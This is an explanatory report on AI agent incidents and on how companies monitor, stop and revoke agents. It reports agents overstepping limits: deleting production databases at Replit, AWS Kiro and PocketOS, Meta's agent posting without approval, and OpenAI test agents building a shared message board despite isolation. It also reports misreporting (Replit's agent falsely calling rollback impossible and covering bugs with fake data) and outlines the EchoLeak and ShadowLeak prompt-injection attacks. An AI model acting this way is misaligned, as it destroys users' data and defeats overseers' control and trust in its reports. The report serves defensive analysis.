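Sometimes an access control does fail, because the service that supplies the data makes a mistake. This happened in 2025 at Asana, which sells project management software. Its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server lets AI assistants search a company's tasks, create new ones and write reports about them. Lyons reports in The Register that Asana opened the server on 1 May, discovered a flaw on 4 June and took the server offline from 5 to 17 June.

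Asana warned customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed" their information to other users of the server, according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). Users could see only the types of project, team and task data that their own permissions covered, but the data could belong to another company. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), which lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

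A commentator in SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a security newsletter, attributed the flaw in Asana's AI feature to incomplete enforcement of access controls. An assistant could therefore send a valid request, within the permissions the server enforced, and receive another company's tasks, which Asana had meant to block. UpGuard reported no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw or seen another customer's data, so TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* went too far in calling the episode "a month of leaks".

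In March 2026 an agent's wrong answer contributed to a data exposure inside Meta, although the agent did not handle the exposed data itself. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee who followed the answer made sensitive company and user data available to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted almost two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its severity scale. The Information, a technology news outlet that had seen Meta's incident report, first reported the incident, and Meta confirmed it.

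Meta blamed the employee more than the agent. In Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, a spokesperson says that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the exposure. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that other security issues reportedly contributed. The agent took no action on the data, but it did act by posting on the forum, which it evidently had permission to do. If the software had held the answer as a draft, the engineer who asked for it would have had a chance to spot the error.

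### Prompt injection

A language model receives instructions and retrieved documents as one text, so it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only use as information. Reddy and Gujral point out that software can check a form field against a fixed format, but ordinary language has no such format, so a filter cannot determine with certainty whether a sentence in an email is meant as an instruction.

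An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads text the attacker supplied, the agent has access to valuable data, and there is some way for that data to get out. An office assistant that reads incoming email meets the first two conditions in normal use.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. It has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in detail, but its outline is enough here:

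1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence but contains instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and places confidential details from the documents inside a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software contacts that address automatically in order to display the answer, and this delivers the details to the attacker.

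The employee would not have had to click on anything. The email could also have included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had built defences against several of these steps. One filter looked for injected instructions, but the wording of the email got past it. Another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. A third control limited the addresses the chat window could contact, but its approved list included a Microsoft service that would forward requests elsewhere.

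Copilot stayed within its permissions when it read the documents, because the employee was entitled to read them. Copilot could not send email, so the attack had to get the data out by another route, which Microsoft's filters should have blocked. Copilot also lacked a check to keep text from outside the company from influencing what it did with internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two, and they note that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. However, an assistant that ignores outside email is less useful to anyone who deals with customers.

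No customer is known to have suffered harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. It adds that Microsoft reported no known exploitation. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Both scores measure how serious an attack could be, so neither is evidence that one took place.

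Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. "Weaponized" is a little strong, since only researchers are known to have used the flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier vulnerability in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and ended with data in a web address, but the user had to click a link. EchoLeak required no click, so the victim lost that last chance to notice the attack.

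### Theft of the credentials an agent holds

An attacker who has an agent's credential does not need to manipulate the agent. Many companies use agents from outside suppliers and connect them to their own systems by issuing access tokens, which the supplier stores. Anyone who steals those tokens can send requests directly to every connected system.

Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, held tokens of this kind for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott.

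Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves exported large volumes of data from numerous companies between 8 August and at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, which could allow further thefts. Support cases are a good place to find passwords because customers sometimes include them in requests for help. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

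The thieves also used Drift tokens outside Salesforce. On 9 August they read email in what Larsen and colleagues call a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. By 28 August Google was advising Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which may include some from which the thieves took nothing.

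Salesforce's systems checked that each token was genuine and allowed the request. The stolen tokens passed both checks, so the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce itself. Their requests stayed within the permissions granted to the Drift integration, even though the agent did not make them. Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have blocked at least some of the requests, because Google traced many of the addresses involved to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

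The language model played no part in this theft, so improving the agent's judgement would not have prevented it. A conventional connector with the same tokens would have been just as exposed. The case still belongs among agent incidents because agents are useful only when customers connect them to valuable data, which makes their suppliers attractive targets.

### What "data exposure" can mean

Commentators often group these cases together as AI data leaks, but what investigators and companies have established about them varies a great deal.

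| Case | Granted permissions | Who could have reached the data | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Copilot stayed within them when reading; separate filters failed to keep the data in | An attacker who could email an employee | Researchers demonstrated the flaw; no known victims |
| Asana | Assistants stayed within the rules the server enforced, but the server enforced too few | Other companies using the same feature | Exposure was possible for about five weeks; no known viewing |
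| Meta | The agent could post to the forum but had no approval for this post | Meta engineers without authorisation | Data was accessible internally for almost two hours |
| Salesloft Drift | Thieves used the integration's permissions | The thieves | Thieves exported data from numerous companies |

EchoLeak is a vulnerability that researchers showed could be exploited. The Meta incident exposed data inside the company, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made the data public. Only Salesloft Drift is a confirmed leak to outsiders. Asana's case falls between Meta's and Salesloft Drift's, because people at other companies could have read the data but nobody is known to have done so.

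A security manager at any of the affected companies could reasonably tick "data exposure" in a survey. The answer could mean exposure to colleagues, as at Meta, or to strangers who may have seen nothing, as at an Asana customer. A company that had used Copilot before the fix might also count EchoLeak if its security team had treated the announcement as an incident and spent a week investigating it. The surveys do not separate these cases. SailPoint's published categories, for example, do not specify who received the data.

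Whether a theft like the one at Salesloft counts as an incident also depends on how the survey question is worded. It would not fit SailPoint's category of agents that "have taken unintended actions", because the agent took none. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance asked about "agent-related" incidents in the previous 12 months, which could well include it. The theft happened in August 2025, within that period, so a single theft from one supplier may have led many companies to answer "yes". A high incident rate can therefore result from a few failures at widely used suppliers as well as from many separate mistakes by agents.

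### Why monitoring built for people misses these events

Security teams have long watched for signs that someone has taken over an employee's account, such as repeated failed logins, activity at three in the morning, a connection from an unfamiliar country, or a sudden download of thousands of files. These signs work because most people have regular habits and read at a limited speed.

Unusual activity is harder to spot in an agent than in an employee because an agent has fewer regular habits. It may work all night, open thousands of records in an hour and take different steps for each task. Its logins succeed because its credential is valid, and when it retrieves too much data, the log shows only another permitted read among many.

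Adding an alert for every read of sensitive data does not solve this. Suppose that each day the customer-reply agent properly opens payment history for 2,000 billing questions and needlessly opens it for 20 questions about parcels. The alert would go off 2,020 times a day, and only about 1% of those alerts would be for needless reads. If each alert took five minutes to check, the security team would need about 168 hours to check one day's alerts.

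The same difficulty helped the Drift thieves. As CyberInsider notes, they used valid credentials to run structured queries, which is also how a legitimate integration fetches data. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves counted records of several types, listed user accounts and retrieved support cases. A sales tool might make any one of these requests when it synchronises its data.

The theft left traces, however. Some requests came through Tor, and one of the programs used was labeled in its requests as a tool for fetching data from multiple Salesforce customers. The thieves deleted some records of their queries, but the underlying logs survived, and Google could tell companies which IP addresses and program names to search for. A company that monitored where its integrations connected from might have caught the theft early, but many probably watched their employees' logins more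 closely than those of a chat tool's service account.

Companies' security tools may also miss data that an agent leaks. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in June 2025 in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search a user's Gmail and browse the web. A crafted email could make the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the transfer might never have appeared in the user's browser or in the security software on the company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

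After the Asana flaw, a commentator in SANS's newsletter advised administrators to check the logs for MCP access and to read AI-generated summaries and answers for anything that seemed to belong to another organisation. A log entry would show only that an assistant had fetched a task, so someone might have to read the answer and notice an unfamiliar company's name to find out whose task it was.

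## How agents disrupt operations with actions they were allowed to take

Companies usually notice disruptions, unlike some leaks, because something stops working. By then the agent has often finished the action that caused the problem. Typically, the agent runs into an obstacle or misreads the state of a system, takes a drastic step that its permissions allow, and affects other systems before anyone reads the log.

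### From an obstacle to an outage

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a nightly job that copies new orders from its web shop to its warehouse. The agent's account can create and delete database tables, because repairs sometimes need both.

1. The agent looks for the latest orders but searches for the wrong date, so the database returns nothing. The model treats the empty result as a sign that the table is damaged.
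2. The model produces a call that deletes the table and creates a new one. The database checks that the account may delete tables and carries out the call.
3. The warehouse software reads the new, empty table and prints no packing lists. The customer-reply agent reads it too and tells customers that they have no orders.
4. In the morning a warehouse manager asks why there is nothing to pack. An engineer eventually finds the deletion among hundreds of other permitted actions in the log.

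Programmers routinely fix test systems by deleting and rebuilding them, because the data is disposable and starting over is quicker than diagnosing the problem. The same command works on a live system, and the only difference may be that the live data exists nowhere else. The model may not have that information, or may have it and still delete the data.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it almost daily. He was building a web app for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

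Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes his instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", from his screenshots. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce it.

The agent also had direct access to the live data. Until then, Replit's apps had used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a Replit announcement reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that the two would share a database.

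On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production (live) database. It held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to the agent's replies, quoted by LatestLY, the command was "npm run db:push". Each project defines its own shortcuts of this kind, but this one probably called Drizzle, a database tool that Replit uses today. A push in Drizzle changes a database's structure directly to match the app's code, and Drizzle recommends it for prototypes and local development. If the code no longer includes a table, the push can delete that table and its data.

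When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a code freeze, it replied that it had. It rated the damage at 95 out of 100 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model's confession is weak evidence of what happened, and this agent also claimed to have destroyed "months of work" when Lemkin was only on his ninth day with the tool. Better evidence for the deletion itself comes from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

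The agent made its most consequential error after the deletion, when it told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He called the false statement a lie, and SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. A simpler explanation is that the agent lacked the information to answer correctly, since both Masad and SaaStr say that it did not have access to the right internal documents. Lemkin had more reason to complain of deception in his earlier posts, in which he said that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports.

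The technology news site The Stack was sceptical of the affair, pointing out that Lemkin had not published his full prompts, that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback, and that "production" was a grand term for a project built so quickly. These are fair reasons to doubt that the deletion did much business damage, but Replit confirmed that an agent working on development could delete live data.

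Replit's main change was to give each app separate development and production databases, initially in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit also improved its restore function, made the agent search Replit's documentation, and added a mode that lets users plan with the agent without changing code. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin had reported that the agent broke another freeze within seconds of his posting about the problem.

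Separate databases are a stronger remedy because they do not depend on the agent following an instruction. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Some risk remains when a user publishes an update, because Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

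### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a more disputed incident in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention" in each of two recent outages, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

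Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI, in a published rebuttal. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from Amazon's replies, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

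The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's post calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and it does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper had already printed Amazon's explanation that user error was the cause. It had also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

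Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was denying only that it happened in AWS. Both sides have reasons to slant the story. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and some of its employees are sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools.

### What "caused by an agent" means when a person set the permissions

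If the press account is right, the outage required both a misconfigured role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose it, and removing either would have prevented the outage. Amazon correctly argues that such a role could have led to the same outage with any developer tool, or by hand, but calling this outage "user error, not AI" leaves out the agent's part in it.

Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved a request to delete the environment or had let Kiro work without asking. "User error" is a reasonable description if the engineer approved the request, because a person made the decision. If Kiro was working without asking, it chose the deletion itself, and the engineer's mistake was to allow it that choice. The senior employee's remark suggests the second possibility.

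Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would need to compare the rate of destructive errors per change for agents and for engineers with the same access, but its published statements include no such figures. Even if the rates were equal, agents could cause more outages in total because they can make many more changes in a day.

Amazon's reasoning would also exclude too many incidents if every company used it. When an agent does harm within its permissions, someone has almost always given it more access than the task required. A company could therefore attribute every such incident to access control and report that its agents had caused none.

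At the other extreme, counting every outage that involved AI would include too much. In March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a week, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki. An agent that gives an engineer bad advice has not changed any system itself. According to CNBC's reporting in Fortune (2026), an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was a user error unrelated to AI.

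A workable rule is to count an incident as caused by an agent if the agent chose and carried out the harmful action, and to record the permission error separately. The rule does not assign blame, which belongs to people and companies either way. Surveys do not apply such a rule, so two people at Amazon could honestly give different answers about the December outage, depending on whether they accepted their employer's explanation.

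### PocketOS and the backups behind the same credential

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in April 2026. Cursor sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the request also deleted the backups stored there.

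According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held both the live data and the recent backups. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the agent's own explanation.

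The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. But PocketOS may not have made that decision knowingly. If The Verge's account is right, the company left a token where the agent could access it and didn't understand what the token could do.

The backups were stored on the same volume as the data, so they could have helped restore a few damaged records but were lost when the whole volume was deleted. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, and its customers went into a weekend without recent reservation records, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the data from disaster backups that it kept elsewhere.

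### Wrong orders, messages and refunds

In the Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents, an agent reportedly deleted data or part of a system. An agent can also take the wrong business action without damaging any system, such as ordering 500 chairs instead of 50. Some respondents to SailPoint's survey reported inappropriate orders.

Wrong business actions are harder to notice because nothing stops working. Suppose a company's policy is to refund the $5 delivery fee when a parcel is late, and its agent refunds the whole $60 order instead. Each refund is $55 too high but looks like any other refund in the payment system. At 40 refunds a day, the company loses $2,200 a day. If the accounts team finds the error after 30 days, the company has lost $66,000.

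They are also harder to undo, because the effect lies outside the company's systems. If engineers restored the purchasing database to its state before the chair order, they would erase the company's record of it, but the supplier would still deliver 500 chairs. The company has to ask the supplier to cancel, and the supplier may refuse or charge a fee. Customers who received too much money may already have spent it, and the company can't take back a message that a customer has read.

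A technical failure can also lead to wrong business actions. In the warehouse example, engineers could restore the order table in an hour, but the customer-reply agent would already have told people they had no orders. Some might have bought the same goods elsewhere.

### What decides the size of the damage

Stopping an agent quickly can limit harm that builds up over many actions, but not harm done in a single action. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to read the request, understand it and intervene. Only a control that acted before the request, or a backup that survived it, could have helped. By contrast, an agent that sends 20 wrong emails a minute will have sent 100 if someone stops it after five minutes and 1,200 after an hour.

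Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the system as on the action itself. Some services do not erase data immediately when asked to delete it. Replit, for example, can recover a removed production database for seven days. Its checkpoints also cover an app's code, files and connected databases, according to Replit's documentation. But a rollback discards every legitimate change made since the checkpoint. A shop loses almost nothing if it rolls back one minute after a bad deletion, but if it discovers the deletion a day later, it may have to choose between recovering the missing records and keeping a day of new orders.

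Keeping test and live systems separate limits the harm an agent can do while it experiments. If Lemkin's app had had separate test and live databases, the same command would probably have deleted only test data. But an agent restricted to a test environment can still delete live data if it obtains a credential that allows it to, such as a token a developer left in a file.

The harm an outage causes depends more on how many other systems rely on the damaged one than on how long the outage lasts. The Kiro outage lasted 13 hours, but it affected a tool for viewing costs, and customers' applications could run without it. An unrelated AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. If Kiro had deleted part of a database service that other products relied on, the same decision could have done far more damage.

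A backup is independent if the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the copy. Companies can do this by keeping copies in a separate account that no agent can reach. They can then lose only the records added or changed since the last copy, which is up to a day of records if they make a copy every night. PocketOS would have lost three months of records if Railway had not had its own copy.

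Staff also need to know that a backup exists and works. SaaStr advises companies to check their recovery procedures without relying on what an agent tells them. Lemkin could have restored his data as soon as he discovered the deletion, but the agent's false statement nearly convinced him that it was permanently lost.

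## What has to happen for an agent to stop

Suppose the company whose agent refunds whole orders instead of delivery fees has discovered the error. A manager presses "Stop" on the agent's control page, which then shows the agent as stopped, but refunds continue all afternoon. A sub-agent that the first agent started to share the work is still running, and the payment system is still processing 60 refund requests it had already accepted. At midnight, a scheduled job will start the agent again.

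Stopping an agent takes several steps because running programs, credentials and requests waiting in other systems can each cause further actions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a company cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the program exit. The unwanted action can still happen because a queue had already accepted a message requesting it, and a worker program on another system can act on that message.

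### The steps of a stop

| Step | What it involves for the refund agent | What continues if the company leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the behaviour | A person or a program spots refunds larger than the delivery fee | Everything |
| Decide to act | Someone with authority, or a rule set in advance, orders the stop | The agent pays refunds while staff discuss whether they are wrong |
| Find every running copy and sub-agent | Engineers list the agent's processes, including those on suppliers' servers | The copies nobody found |
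| Halt the processes | Engineers end the programs that call the model and the tools | The agent plans further steps and uses any credential that still works |
| Revoke the credentials | The payment system, helpdesk and database stop accepting the agent's keys and tokens | Anyone who holds a copy of a token can make refunds |
| Cancel queued and scheduled work | Engineers delete the 60 waiting refunds and the midnight job | The payment system pays the refunds even though the agent is gone |
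| Cut network access | A firewall blocks connections from the agent's servers | A missed process can reach services whose credentials nobody revoked, or that need none |
| Repair half-finished transactions | Staff compare the refunds paid with the orders and correct the records | Customers and accounts stay in an inconsistent state |
| Prevent an automatic restart | Engineers disable the software that restarts failed programs | A new copy starts, perhaps within seconds, and may obtain new credentials |

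The order of the steps for stopping an agent can change. Many companies run software that restarts any program that exits, so engineers should disable that software before they halt the agent. If finding every copy of the agent would take an hour, revoking a credential that all the copies share is quicker, because this works wherever they are running. Disconnecting the company's own network has no effect on an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, so revocation matters most for such agents.

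Revoking a shared credential can also stop work that has nothing to do with the incident. Zhu and Wang give the example of a worker program that serves two separate authorities. Deleting it would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it alone could let it finish the work the company wanted to stop. They propose letting the worker continue only with tasks it can justify under the remaining authority.

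Staff may also notice a warning without understanding what it means. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used shared credentials to build a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance was not apparent and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the storage that held the board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

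### What the stop function in agent software does

Developers often build agents on a framework, ready-made software that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The test programs used no language model, and their tools only wrote a line to a log, so the log showed exactly when each action took place relative to the stop.

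None of the six reliably prevented further actions. When Khan cancelled a run, a tool that was already running often finished its work after the framework had reported the cancellation. In some frameworks, actions also took place after a timeout had been reported. One framework avoided this problem because it did not allow time limits on tools it could not cancel.

Pausing for human approval failed in a different way. All five frameworks that could pause before an action held back only the action that needed approval. If the model requested a large refund that needed a manager's approval and, at the same time, an email confirming it, the customer could receive the email while the manager was still deciding. Rejecting the refund would not undo the email.

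Khan also connected real models to the frameworks, and in 215 of 1,200 runs an action took place during a pause. But in more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so this fault did not appear. The fault is probably uncommon in ordinary use, but Khan showed that an attacker could reliably cause it through prompt injection.

A company has even less control over a task its agent has handed to someone else's system. Zhu and Wang explain that the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, both treat cancellation as a request. The other system can acknowledge the request while work it has already started continues.

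### How credential revocation works

If the payment system no longer accepts the agent's credentials, a forgotten copy of the agent can't issue refunds. How soon the system stops accepting them depends on the type of credential.

A long-lived key, such as an API key or the password of a service account, works until someone deletes or replaces it, which may not happen for years. Services usually look up such a key in their own records at every request, so deleting it takes effect almost immediately. Other programs that use the same key will stop working too.

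OAuth uses two kinds of token. The agent sends an access token with each request. When that token expires, often within an hour, the agent gets a new one by sending a refresh token to the authorization server that issued both. The refresh token usually lasts much longer. Revoking only the access token does little to stop the agent, because it can use the refresh token to get another.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to revoke access tokens and refresh tokens. The software that holds the token sends it to a revocation endpoint, a web address on the authorization server. The server checks that the token was issued to that software and then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that cannot revoke access tokens will leave existing ones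 valid after it revokes the refresh token.

The revocation endpoint is awkward to use in an emergency because it accepts requests only from the software that received the token, in this case the agent's own. A security team would normally use the authorization server's administrator controls instead, which the standard allows but does not describe. The endpoint also returns the same success code for an invalid token as for a successful revocation, so a script with a mistyped token would appear to have worked.

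A revoked access token can still work if the service checks it locally. This kind of token contains the account, the permissions, the expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature. A payment system that checks tokens locally, for example, verifies the signature and compares the expiry time with its clock. It does not contact the authorization server, so it does not detect the revocation. If the server issues a one-hour token at 14:00 and the company revokes it at 14:05, the payment system will accept refund requests made with it until 15:00.

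*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes a standard way for a service, such as a payment system, to check whether a token is still active. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies that it is active or inactive. Checking every request adds network traffic, so a service may store the reply and reuse it for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token can keep working during that time. Companies can turn off this storage for sensitive systems if they accept the extra load.

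With continuous access evaluation, the authorization server or another identity system notifies services when access changes, so the services don't have to check. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the notices, including one for a revoked session and one for a changed credential. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so a company could use it for agents. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, defines how systems deliver the notices in its Shared Signals Framework.

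Tulshibagwale (2025) announced in September that the OpenID Foundation had approved the final versions of both standards after more than six years of work. For most of 2025, companies therefore had no final standard for exchanging the notices. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) followed in July and sets out the minimum features products need to exchange them.

| How the service checks an access token | How long a revoked token can keep working |
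|---|---|
| Locally, by signature and expiry time | Until the token expires |
| By introspection at every request | Almost no time |
| By introspection, reusing each reply for five minutes | Up to five minutes |
| Locally, with revocation notices | Until the service receives and applies the notice, or until expiry if it never does |

A revocation notice can also arrive without taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) deliberately created this failure in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, using eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permissions before passing on its requests. Two receivers collected revocation notices, and each forwarded them to four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and saved the notice, so delivery appeared successful, but its gateways let through all 112 of their requests. The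 other receiver's gateways blocked all 113 of theirs.

The nearly even split results from the test's design and is not an estimate of how often revocation fails. In another test, a working agent made 31 requests after a revocation had reached every gateway, and all 31 failed. When the researchers kept the revocation from taking effect, the gateways allowed 344 requests, which led to 145 changes to files and databases.

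### Tokens that agents pass on

A sub-agent may hold its own token, which can remain valid after the company revokes the main agent's access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" in chains of agents where an agent can pass on tokens that services check without contacting the issuer.

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit sub-agents' access. *AIP* (2026), a design for an agent identity protocol, gives a sub-agent a token with narrower permissions that typically expires within minutes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses credentials that work only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running, so sub-agents lose access soon after the company halts the parent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests that services could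 check every token in the chain back to the original, so that revoking one would disable all those below it.

These designs make normal operation slower or more fragile. A service that checks a chain of tokens takes longer to respond as the chain grows. An agent with five-minute tokens must renew them 12 times an hour. If the authorization server is down for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it stops.

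### How many actions happen before a stop takes effect

A rough formula gives the number of actions an agent takes before it stops:

actions taken ≈ action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose an agent performs 2 actions a second. If staff need 15 minutes to notice the problem and decide to act, and the stop then works instantly, the agent takes 1,800 actions (2 × 900 seconds). If the agent also has a sub-agent that works at the same speed and whose access token stays valid for an hour after the stop, the sub-agent can take another 7,200 actions (2 × 3,600 seconds). That is four times as many as the main agent took before the stop.

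With a one-hour token, the sub-agent could keep acting for at most an hour after the stop. Part of the hour has usually passed before the stop, so on average half an hour would remain, enough for 3,600 actions. If the token lasted only five minutes, the sub-agent could add at most 600 actions.

A company should first shorten whichever delay is longest. In the Salesloft Drift theft, 12 days passed between the first exports and the revocation of the tokens. A revocation that took effect an hour faster would have changed little, but detecting the theft on the first day could have prevented most of it.

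The formula counts an agent's actions but doesn't measure the damage they do. An agent could look up 1,800 delivery dates without harming anyone, while the agent at PocketOS reportedly deleted a database with one request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations. An agent with a limit of 100 could take at most 100 actions, however long it took to stop.

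### Pausing, restricting, isolating and terminating

Staff can choose a milder measure than ending the agent altogether, and the best choice depends on what they think has gone wrong.

| Measure | What it does | When it is safer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent before its next action and keeps its working state | Staff are unsure whether anything is wrong, or expect to resume the task | Credentials stay valid, and work already passed to other systems continues |
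| Restrict to read-only | Removes permission to change or send anything | The agent makes wrong changes, but people still need its answers | The agent can still retrieve data that it should not see |
| Isolate | Blocks the agent's connections but leaves its program and memory intact | An outsider may be controlling the agent, or investigators need evidence | Queued work and sub-agents on other systems continue |
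| Terminate | Ends the processes and revokes the credentials | Someone has stolen a credential, or staff no longer trust the agent's working state | Unsaved work is lost, and transactions may remain half finished |

Read-only access would stop the refund agent's overpayments and still let support staff ask it about orders. Read-only access would be a poor choice for an agent that leaks data, because data can still leave the company inside a web address, as in EchoLeak.

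By the time an alert comes, stopping only the agent that made the mistake may also not be enough. Zhan and colleagues showed this with a home-control system in which one agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule for a lamp. A separate agent controlled other devices and did not use the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began answering requests, and without any intervention, 13 wrong lamp commands followed.

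Blocking the faulty agent's output changed nothing, because the assistant had already read the faulty schedule. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped a separate agent's work. The researchers' system removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, which prevented all 13 wrong commands and let the separate agent keep working normally. The assistant still gave users about 33 answers that relied on the faulty schedule, roughly as many as with no intervention. Fully quarantining the assistant prevented those answers too, but left users without an assistant.

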